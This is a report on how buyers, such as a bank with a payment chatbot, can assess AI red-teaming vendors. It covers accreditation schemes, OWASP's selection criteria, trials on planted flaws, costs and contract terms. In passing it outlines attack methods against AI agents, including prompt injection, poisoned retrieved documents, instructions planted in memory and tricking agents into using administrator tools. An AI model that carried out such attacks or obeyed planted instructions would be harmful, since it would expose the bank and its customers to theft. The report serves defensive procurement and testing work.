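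The NCSC warns in its buyer's guide that it has not assessed any CHECK member's ability to analyse specialist technologies, such as industrial control systems, and advises buyers to verify vendors' claims about them. A bank should treat a CHECK firm's claims about AI with the same caution. The results of the sampling are confidential between the NCSC and the firm, so a buyer can learn that a vendor is a member but not whether its recent reports were excellent or barely acceptable.

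### CREST, CBEST and TIBER-EU

CREST, a non-profit body founded in 2006, accredits security firms around the world. Its full review covers service delivery, security practices, staff competence and overall governance, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *CREST introduces a staged pathway for advancement to globally-recognised CREST cybersecurity accreditation*. CREST publishes a company-wide standard and separate standards for services such as penetration testing, incident response and security architecture. A buyer therefore cannot tell from "CREST-accredited" on a website which services a firm is accredited for. Accreditation for incident response, for example, does not show that a firm can do penetration testing.

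CBEST and TIBER-EU are frameworks for running a test, not accreditation schemes. The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments* describes a process in which attacks must be based on real threats to the organisation's activities and on the harm that a failure could do to the wider economy. CBEST draws on CREST's accreditation of firms and certification of individuals to establish that testers are competent. TIBER-EU, the European Central Bank's counterpart, also starts from threat intelligence, but it leaves the tested institution to check that its providers meet published requirements.

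Experience with either framework is still a good sign, because the testers have had to work from a threat model instead of a list of favourite attacks. The bank should ask whether any of those tests involved an AI system.

The schemes also differ in how they handle bad work. CHECK firms must seek feedback from clients, who can write to the NCSC at any time. The NCSC can also exclude a firm after a background check. CREST has a complaints and discipline process. Its chief executive, Nick Benson, says this process lets CREST enforce its accreditations in a way it couldn't enforce a voluntary pledge (Poireault, 2026, *New CREST AI Standards to Deliver AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation*).

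Like a reference from a former client, a complaints process won't reveal flaws the client didn't notice, so a vendor that tests superficially but delivers on time could go years without a complaint.

### Has accreditation improved testing?

The claim that accredited firms test better than others is separate from the claim that accreditation made them better. If good firms are more likely to apply, the first could be true and the second false. A bank choosing a vendor only needs to know whether accredited firms test better, but a government that wants to raise standards needs to know whether accreditation improves firms.

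The schemes' documents do not answer either question. The CHECK buyer's guide gives no figures for how many flaws member firms find, and outsiders cannot use the sampling results to tell good members from poor ones because the results are confidential. CREST and CHECK had both been running for years when Knowles, Baron and McGarr found penetration testing inconsistent. Accreditation had evidently not made it consistent, though the services might have been worse without it.

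The most direct comparison comes from Rahaman and colleagues' study of payment-card scanners. The four approved scanners found an average of about 18 of the 29 detectable flaws, and the two unapproved ones found about 12. But most of that gap comes from one poor unapproved scanner. A proper study of AI red teaming would need many more firms.

An invented example shows how much a fairly good scheme might help. Suppose a third of vendors find 80% of severe flaws, a third find 50% and a third find 20%. A buyer who picks at random gets an average detection rate of 50%. If an accreditor rejects three quarters of the weakest group and accepts everyone else, the average among accredited vendors is 60%. That is a useful gain, but one accredited vendor in nine still finds only 20% of the flaws, and accreditation doesn't help the buyer tell the 50% vendors from the 80% ones.

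The gain also depends on who applies. If half of the best vendors don't apply because of the cost or paperwork, the average among accredited vendors falls to 54%, and a buyer who insists on accreditation does little better than one who picks at random.

Entry requirements are therefore part of a scheme's quality. CHECK membership is free, but The Cyber Scheme's guide says a firm needs a paid security certificate (Cyber Essentials Plus), at least one team leader with a paid professional title, and two recent reports by a proposed team leader. Applications open only from time to time. These conditions might delay a two-person firm by a year but would have little effect on an established one. The scheme's documents do not show whether the conditions have kept small firms out or raised fees.

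### Accreditation for using AI

In 2026 CREST launched two AI accreditations with confusingly similar names. The first, AI-Enabled Penetration Testing, opened on July 28 as an optional addition to CREST's penetration testing standard for firms that use AI in their own work. Simpson (2026), writing for CREST, says it covers how a firm governs and oversees its use of AI, and how open the firm is with clients about that use. In CREST's research, 69% of penetration testing providers already used AI, and 85% expected clients to demand more transparency about its use.

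Poireault (2026) reports in *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* that ten firms, including ImmuniWeb, JUMPSEC, Packetlabs and Thoropass, had the accreditation by September 3. The whole process had taken 37 days or less. Benson had said at the launch that waiting a few more months would have made the accreditation less meaningful. The speed may only reflect good preparation, since the standards grew out of principles that CREST had published in March. But it suggests that CREST reviewed documents and practices, and probably didn't run long trials.

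A firm with this accreditation might use a language model to test ordinary websites and never attack a chatbot. The accreditation matters to the bank if the vendor plans to feed customer records into an AI tool, but it doesn't show that the vendor can find a prompt injection.

A certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, can cause the same confusion. It is evidence that a vendor manages its own AI in an orderly way, not that it is skilled at attacking other organisations' AI. Britain's UKAS has accredited the standards company BSI to issue these certificates.

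### Accreditation for testing AI

CREST's second scheme, Security Testing of AI, which opened on August 25, does cover the service the bank wants to buy. According to *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms* (Tarre, 2026), assessors look at a provider's technical expertise, methods, tools, quality controls and the evidence behind its conclusions. The standard treats the target as a whole system, including its instructions, data sources, memory and tools, and any other software that acts on the AI's output. A vendor that only sent prompts to the bank's model, without checking what happened in the account database, would not meet the standard.

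By November 11 four firms had qualified. *Capture The Bug wins CREST AI security testing accolade* (Salivio, 2026) names them as Capture The Bug, Cyberis Reply, CyberLab and Swarmnetics. None was among the ten firms CREST had recognised in September for their use of AI.

Applicants must already hold CREST's penetration testing accreditation or apply for it at the same time, according to Compare the Cloud's *Testing the testers*. This mostly helps the bank, because a chatbot that moves money also needs a conventional penetration test. But the rule could exclude a small group of language-model specialists who have never tested a network.

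Singapore has a separate scheme, the AI Tester Accreditation Programme. The AI Verify Foundation, a subsidiary of the country's media and communications regulator, runs it. The first five accredited firms, announced on October 14, were AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) reports the regulator's chief executive as saying that the programme recognises each firm only for specific kinds of testing.

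The table compares the three accreditations a bank is most likely to see from an AI red-teaming vendor, excluding the one for using AI.

| | CHECK | CREST, Security Testing of AI | Singapore's programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Penetration tests, with annexes on infrastructure and web applications | Security tests of systems that use generative AI | Tests of generative AI applications for safety, reliability and governance risks |
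| Procedures | Prescribed method and report format | The firm's methods, tools, governance and quality controls | Operational readiness and capacity |
| People | Professional titles and security clearance | Practitioners' competence | The firm's competence in the tests it offers |
| Past work | Two reports on entry, then random samples | Evidence behind the firm's conclusions | Track record |
| After entry | Sampling throughout the year | Complaints and discipline | Renewal every 12 months |

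None of these published descriptions mentions a trial in which the whole firm has to find known flaws. The bank can ask an accredited vendor whether the assessors ever watched it attack a system and, if so, how they judged its performance.

AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* in Singapore lists risks that an assessment does not cover, including differences between deployments and risks from integration with third-party systems. Some of the bank's worst risks come from integration, because its chatbot connects to other software that moves money. But the programme covers reliability as well as security, so it might be the better guide to a vendor's skill at catching wrong advice about a disputed payment. The foundation charges no fees but expects firms to commit to doing business in Singapore.

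### Britain plans to start with people

Britain's technology department (DSIT) considered a different order in its September 2025 roadmap for AI assurance. It counted more than 524 companies in the British AI assurance market but found that independent assurance firms were a fairly small part of it.

The roadmap assesses three ways to raise quality: certifying or registering individual professionals, certifying particular processes such as a bias audit, and accrediting firms. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the department decided to begin with individuals and leave processes and firms for later. ISMS.online's *Can the UK create a multibillion pound AI assurance sector* gives the reasons. Standard processes could make services more consistent, but they might shut out small firms that lack the resources to comply. UKAS could judge whether a firm is competent and impartial, but it had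 few standards to judge against.

A consortium has since begun the first step. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) reports that the consortium has a year to write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, and to map the information that assurance providers need from their clients. This work would prepare for a later professional certificate.

Certifying individual testers first is sensible where nobody agrees on the method, because skilled testers, unlike a fixed process, can adapt when attacks change. But clients hire firms, and a firm can give its certified testers two days for a job that needs three weeks. Only a scheme that includes inspecting the firm would reveal this.

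### Accredit now or wait?

The strongest reason to accredit firms now is that companies are already buying their services. EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026) reports that when Singapore announced its programme in May, the foundation argued that businesses struggled to identify capable testers because nobody had clearly defined a qualified one. Without accreditation, buyers rely on client logos and advertised success rates, which are worse guides to quality. Much of good practice also doesn't depend on the latest attacks, so an accreditor can already check that a vendor keeps complete logs, uses account records to confirm that a payment was stolen, and names the languages it did not test.

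However, there is no settled way to tell whether a test was thorough, which is the most important part of the method. Singapore has proposed an international standard for red-teaming methods, ISO/IEC 42119-8. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* says the standard would make results easier to reproduce and compare. Singapore is therefore accrediting testers while still seeking agreement on how they should test. A standard that named specific attacks could also end up rewarding vendors for repeating them after they become outdated.

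A badly designed requirement can do little good even when companies obey it. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* cites a 2021 New York City law that made employers commission audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

These objections count heavily against a permanent label that certifies a vendor as thorough, but much less against a narrow label that expires soon. Singapore's twelve-month limit lets the foundation change its criteria at each renewal, and a scheme could add trials on planted flaws once someone has worked out how to score them. The greater danger is that buyers will assume a vendor is good at red teaming in general when the label shows only that it was competent in certain tests on a certain date.

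Companies may hire outside assessors before the argument is settled. Under the White House accord of September 29, large AI companies promised to have outsiders assess their safety controls. On December 3, according to Reuters, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the controls are due on January 31, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors.

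The accord does not define who is qualified to do this work, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, so her company would probably gain from a rule that favoured accredited assessors. Her warning is still sound, because the accord as she describes it would let a developer hire a firm that had helped to design the controls, or one that agreed to leave the most serious risks out of scope.

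CREST's new accreditation would not fill this gap on its own. It covers the security of applications built with AI, but the accord's auditors have to judge the internal controls of companies that train the most powerful models. Desai argues that this work requires both technical evaluators, who understand how models behave under attack, and auditors, who know how to examine a company's controls, and that neither background qualifies someone to assess everything.

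## How can a buyer compare vendors before and after signing?

Accreditation can shorten the bank's list of vendors, but the bank still has to work out which would do best against its own chatbot. OWASP has written criteria for this, which the bank can use to reject unsuitable vendors before paying for a trial.

### OWASP's criteria

OWASP's GenAI Security Project, a volunteer effort with more than 25,000 members, published criteria for choosing AI red-teaming vendors on February 4 (OWASP, 2026). According to Help Net Security, the criteria are for security chiefs, security architects, governance teams and purchasing managers who have to decide under pressure.

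Some of the project's backers sell services of the kind the criteria assess. In a press release, OWASP (2026) names Fujitsu, which is developing its own language-model scanners, as a sponsor and contributor. SPLX, a red-teaming platform that Zscaler has bought, is a former sponsor. Vendors' knowledge can make such criteria more practical, but vendors are unlikely to propose a requirement that most of them would fail, such as publishing a detection rate.

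OWASP separates simple systems, such as chatbots and assistants that look up documents, from advanced ones, such as agents that use tools. Help Net Security reports that a vendor testing simple systems should be able to hold long hostile conversations, adopt personas and interfere with the documents that an assistant retrieves. A vendor testing advanced systems should also be able to plant instructions in the system's memory and trick an agent that has an ordinary user's permissions into using an administrator's tools.

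In *OWASP "Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0"* (2026), the German testing firm usd objects that this division is too broad. It points out that even a supposedly simple chatbot may handle sensitive data or trigger actions in other software. The bank's chatbot looks simple but belongs in the advanced group because it can move money. A buyer should therefore classify its system by what the system can do and what data it holds.

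The table lists OWASP's main favourable signs, as Help Net Security describes them, and how far the bank could check each one.

| Sign of a good vendor | How the bank can check it | What the bank must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducible findings from long conversations | Rerun attacks from a trial | That later work will be as careful |
| New findings from tests designed for the client | Compare prompts with public collections | That the rest did not come from a private library |
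| Human checks of severe findings | Ask who checked each one and read their notes | How closely that person looked |
| Tests of systems that remember earlier sessions | Look for them in the logs | Little, if the logs are complete |
| Reports that explain the effect on the business | Read a sample report | That the sample is typical |
| Specific answers on storing and sharing client data | Write them into the contract | That the vendor deletes the data |

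The warning signs are stock jailbreaks passed off as original work, vague promises of one-click testing or complete coverage, and tests that examine the model's replies but not its actions. The bank can spot the promises on a vendor's website, but it needs to see prompts and logs to detect the other two.

Neither OWASP's summary nor Help Net Security's account mentions evidence that vendors who meet the criteria find more flaws. Some of the criteria almost certainly matter, since a vendor that never tests a chatbot's memory will not find the flaws there. But a vendor could write clear reports, handle data carefully and still miss most of the flaws. The criteria are therefore better for rejecting vendors than for ranking them. Someone could test the criteria by scoring a dozen vendors against them and comparing the scores with the share of planted flaws each vendor finds.

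usd has two more complaints: the guide gives automated tools too much prominence, and it neglects the websites, apps and servers around the AI. As a seller of expert-led tests, usd has an interest in the first complaint, and the guide does expect people to verify severe findings. The second is more useful to the bank. A vendor could meet every criterion in the table without examining the bank's mobile app.

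### An order that saves money

The bank should start with the cheapest checks and drop vendors as it goes. The costs in this table are invented and based on staff time at $80 an hour.

| Step | Vendors left | Cost to the bank | Weakness it can expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written questions | 8 | 24 hours, or about $1,900 | The vendor sells the wrong service or cannot explain its method |
| Redacted sample report | 4 | 12 hours, or about $1,000 | Poor evidence and inflated severity ratings |
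| Paid trial on a shared target | 2 | $85,000 in fees and 100 hours, or about $93,000 | The vendor misses flaws or reports false ones |
| Contract and acceptance checks | 1 | 40 hours, or about $3,200, plus legal fees | The vendor leaves out agreed work |

To find vendors, the bank could consult OWASP's *AI Security Landscape*, a directory with 39 entries for red teaming. A listing is not a sign of quality, since OWASP (2026) invited vendors to submit their products through an online form, and the introduction states that the directory is not an endorsement.

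### Written questions

The bank should first separate its requirements from its preferences, as the ECB's *TIBER-EU Guidance for Service Provider Procurement* (2025) does for banks that buy conventional red teaming. A vendor that cannot test in Spanish might fail a requirement, while experience with other banks might only be a preference. The bank could then ask each vendor:

- What would you attack? Lenny Zeltser, who helps to maintain a catalogue of AI security products, warns in *Five Questions to Answer Before Buying an AI Security Product* (2026) that some products marketed as AI security actually use AI to protect ordinary networks.
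- Which parts of your service did you build first, and which did you add later? In *A Field Guide to the AI Security Market* (2026), Zeltser classifies about a third of the coverage claims in his catalogue as secondary to the product's main purpose.
- Which attackers and harms would you start with? CSET warns that a red team whose methods do not match the client's priorities can leave it with a false sense of security.
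- How do you decide that an attack has succeeded, and how often is your judge wrong?
- What would you do in each phase of the test? OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026) has eight phases. One of them is persistence, which for a chatbot could mean planting an instruction that stays in its memory.
- Which companies would receive our data, including the providers of any models you use?
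- What would you leave untested at this price?

The last question is hard to answer well without having thought about the bank's system. A vendor that answers "nothing" either has misunderstood the question or is promising complete coverage.

Vendors can easily write polished answers, especially with a language model's help, so the bank should not give high marks for polish. It should put the specific answers into the contract. A vendor that has promised to read every severe transcript by hand should be willing to sign a clause that requires it.

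### The sample report

A redacted report from an earlier job shows how the vendor handles evidence. The bank's engineers can check whether they could repeat an attack from the description, whether the vendor looked at account records, and whether an off-topic reply got the same rating as a theft.

Vendors will send their best report, and a dramatic finding can distract from thin testing. The bank should therefore ask for a report in which the vendor found little. To justify that result, the vendor had to explain what it tried, how many times, and what it did not test. If that explanation is only half a page long, the bank can expect something similar if its own test finds little.

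Some vendors cannot share a client's report, even with the names removed, but they could offer a report on a practice system or a published one. For example, the consultancy Milliman published a summary of a red-team exercise that the security company DeepKeep ran against an AI agent Milliman had built. However, no sample report can show which flaws the vendor missed.

### Two vendors, one target

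Suppose a bank has narrowed its choice to two vendors. It gives each an identical copy of its chatbot with the same 12 planted flaws and pays each its usual fee for a full test. This is an expensive way to choose, but the bank also gets two lists of real weaknesses to fix. For a smaller test, the bank could pay each vendor for a day's work instead.

The results, again invented, look like this.

| | Vendor A | Vendor B |
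|---|---|---|
| Fee | $60,000 | $25,000 |
| Planted flaws found | 9 of 12 (75%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 95% interval for the detection rate | 43% to 95% | 15% to 72% |
| Other distinct, confirmed findings | 22 | 15 |
| Fee per finding, excluding planted flaws | $2,727 | $1,667 |

Vendor B costs much less per finding, but the first findings in any test are usually the easiest, so a vendor that stops early will tend to look cheap on this measure. Vendor A might have found 15 weaknesses in its first $25,000 of work too. The measure also ignores the flaws a vendor missed, which are the ones that can still cost the bank money.

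A probably misses fewer flaws than B, but 12 planted flaws are too few to be sure, and the two intervals overlap between 43% and 72%. If the vendors were equally good and made 14 discoveries between them, A would still make nine or more of them about 11% of the time.

The bank should also look at which flaws each vendor found. If B found every planted flaw that lets a thief move money and A missed two of them, B might be the better choice despite its lower total.

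### The price of a missed flaw

Whether A is worth the extra $35,000 depends on how much harm a missed flaw could do. Let n be the number of severe flaws in the chatbot, d_A and d_B the two detection rates, and L the average loss from one missed flaw. L is the chance that someone exploits the flaw multiplied by the damage. A is worth the higher fee if

n × (d_A − d_B) × L > $35,000.

Suppose the bank expects its next version to have three severe flaws. At the rates measured in the trial, A would find 2.25 of them on average and B would find 1.25. The bank would therefore pay an extra $35,000 to find one more severe flaw, and it should choose A if missing that flaw would cost more than $35,000.

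For a chatbot that can only answer questions about fees, a missed flaw might cost $5,000 in complaints and staff time, so B would be the better choice. For the bank's actual chatbot, a missed flaw might create a 20% chance of a $1 million theft. L is then $200,000, and A is easily worth its fee.

Because the trial was small, the bank should repeat the calculation with a smaller gap between the vendors. If A's detection rate were only 10 percentage points higher, A would find 0.3 more flaws on average, and L would have to exceed about $117,000 to justify the extra fee. A would still be worth it if L were $200,000. If L were $50,000, the choice would depend on whether the measured gap is real, and the bank might want a longer trial before deciding.

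The bank could also combine tests. Two teams from B would cost $50,000 and together find about 66% of severe flaws, if each team's misses were independent of the other's. That is still less than A finds alone, and two teams from one firm probably share tools and habits. Under the same assumption, A and B together would find about 85% for $85,000. Adding B to A would cost about $80,000 for each extra flaw found, which is a reasonable price if missing one costs $200,000.

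### What the contract should say

The trial shows what a vendor can do when it is competing for the job, and the contract has to make it likely that the bank gets work of the same quality after signing.

The first term of the contract should therefore name the testers, ideally those who took part in the trial. If the vendor replaces one without the bank's approval, the bank should be able to cancel or pay less.

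The contract should also set a minimum amount of work, such as 200 hours by the named testers and 50 conversations with every tool. Requiring both makes it harder to satisfy the contract with poor work, because a vendor could meet an hours minimum alone by working slowly, or a conversation minimum alone with short, easy conversations.

The contract should also require full logs, with the complete record of each finding and the attempts that failed. Failed attempts are the only evidence about the parts of the chatbot that withstood attack. Since the logs describe ways to steal from the bank, the contract should say who may read them and when the vendor must delete its copies.

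The fee should include retests. The bank might require the vendor to retest every critical or high-severity repair within 60 days, using both the original attack and reworded versions of it. If each retest costs extra, a product team in a hurry will be tempted to skip it.

The bank should also prepare for a change of owner. Zeltser found that other companies had already acquired more than one in ten products in his catalogue. Two of the six commercial platforms in Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) have announced a sale to a larger company, and CrowdStrike has agreed to buy a third, Dreadnode. CrowdStrike also sells a filter against prompt attacks, so a buyer might ask whether its red team would report weaknesses the filter cannot fix as readily as those it can. The contract should let the bank end the service and take its logs if the vendor is sold.

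Finally, the vendor should be liable for agreed work that it leaves undone. Suppose the contract requires 50 conversations about freezing a card, and the log contains one. The vendor would have to run the other 49 at its own expense or refund that part of the fee. If a thief exploited the card-freezing tool in the meantime, the vendor would also pay damages up to an agreed limit, such as twice its fee. The bank could prove the breach by counting the conversations in the log, without showing what a better tester would have found. To collect damages, it might still have to show that the missing work contributed to the theft.

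### Why vendors will not guarantee to find everything

Few vendors would accept liability for every flaw they miss, though the bank might prefer one that did, because the expected compensation can exceed the fee. Based on the trial, Vendor A would miss an average of 0.75 of the three severe flaws. At $200,000 per missed flaw, it could expect to pay $150,000 in compensation on a job with a $60,000 fee. It would have to charge $210,000 to be no worse off.

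Liability worked well in the laboratory market described earlier, but unlike the sellers there, a red-teaming vendor cannot be sure its diagnosis is correct. It also cannot control what the bank does after the test. The bank might connect a new tool or take six months to fix a reported flaw.

An unlimited guarantee may be less reassuring than it seems. A small firm with few assets can promise to cover a $10 million theft because it would go bankrupt long before it could pay the full amount. The bank should ask for proof of insurance and read the policy's exclusions.

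### Checks before the final payment

The bank can hold back part of the fee, perhaps 20%, until it has checked that the vendor completed the work. Payment should not depend on whether the vendor found problems.

It helps if both sides agree beforehand on what a complete delivery includes. The *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025), from the Japanese government institute AISI Japan, comes with a supplement of example documents that the bank could adapt.

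When the report arrives, the bank's staff check the logs against the contract, including who did the testing, how many hours they worked and how many conversations they ran on each tool. They rerun every critical and high-severity finding and a random sample of the others. They also check that the report lists the threat categories nobody tested.

The staff should also read some of the conversations in which the attack supposedly failed. If the vendor's judge overlooked a success in 5% of them, a random sample of 60 would include at least one such mistake about 95% of the time. Reading all 60 takes five hours at five minutes each. A single overlooked theft would be a good reason to make the vendor check the rest.

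The logs remain useful after the final payment. If a thief later steals money through a payment description, the bank can check whether the testers tried that route. If they tried it 50 times in different ways, they may have been unlucky. If they never tried it although the contract required it, the bank has a claim against the vendor and a strong reason to choose another next time.

### A cheaper version for a small buyer

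A housing charity with a chatbot that books repairs cannot spend $93,000 on a trial, but it could follow the same order with a budget of $5,000.

A buyer should run public attacks itself before paying a vendor. Agent Security Index lists ten open-source tools, including NVIDIA's garak and Promptfoo, which now belongs to OpenAI and is free for up to 10,000 test messages a month. Of the six commercial platforms listed, only Enkrypt AI publishes prices. It has a free plan and paid plans at $149 and $1,499 a month. The index compares published facts about the tools and does not measure how well they find flaws.

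The charity could then send five questions to three specialists, read one sample report from each, and spend most of its money on two days' work by the best candidate. The specialist should concentrate on what the free tools handle badly, such as long conversations and misuse of the booking tool. A one-page contract can cover the tester's name, the hours, the tools to attack, full logs and one retest.

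The charity could prepare three planted flaws in an afternoon. These can reveal a very poor test, but they are too few to rank the candidates. A tester with A's detection rate would miss all three about 2% of the time, and one with B's rate about 20%. The charity could compare candidates before hiring one by asking them to attack FinBot, a free practice agent from OWASP, although some may already know its weaknesses.

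The charity may also save money by giving its chatbot fewer tools. If tenants rarely use the chatbot to change the phone number on their account, the charity can remove that tool instead of paying to test it.
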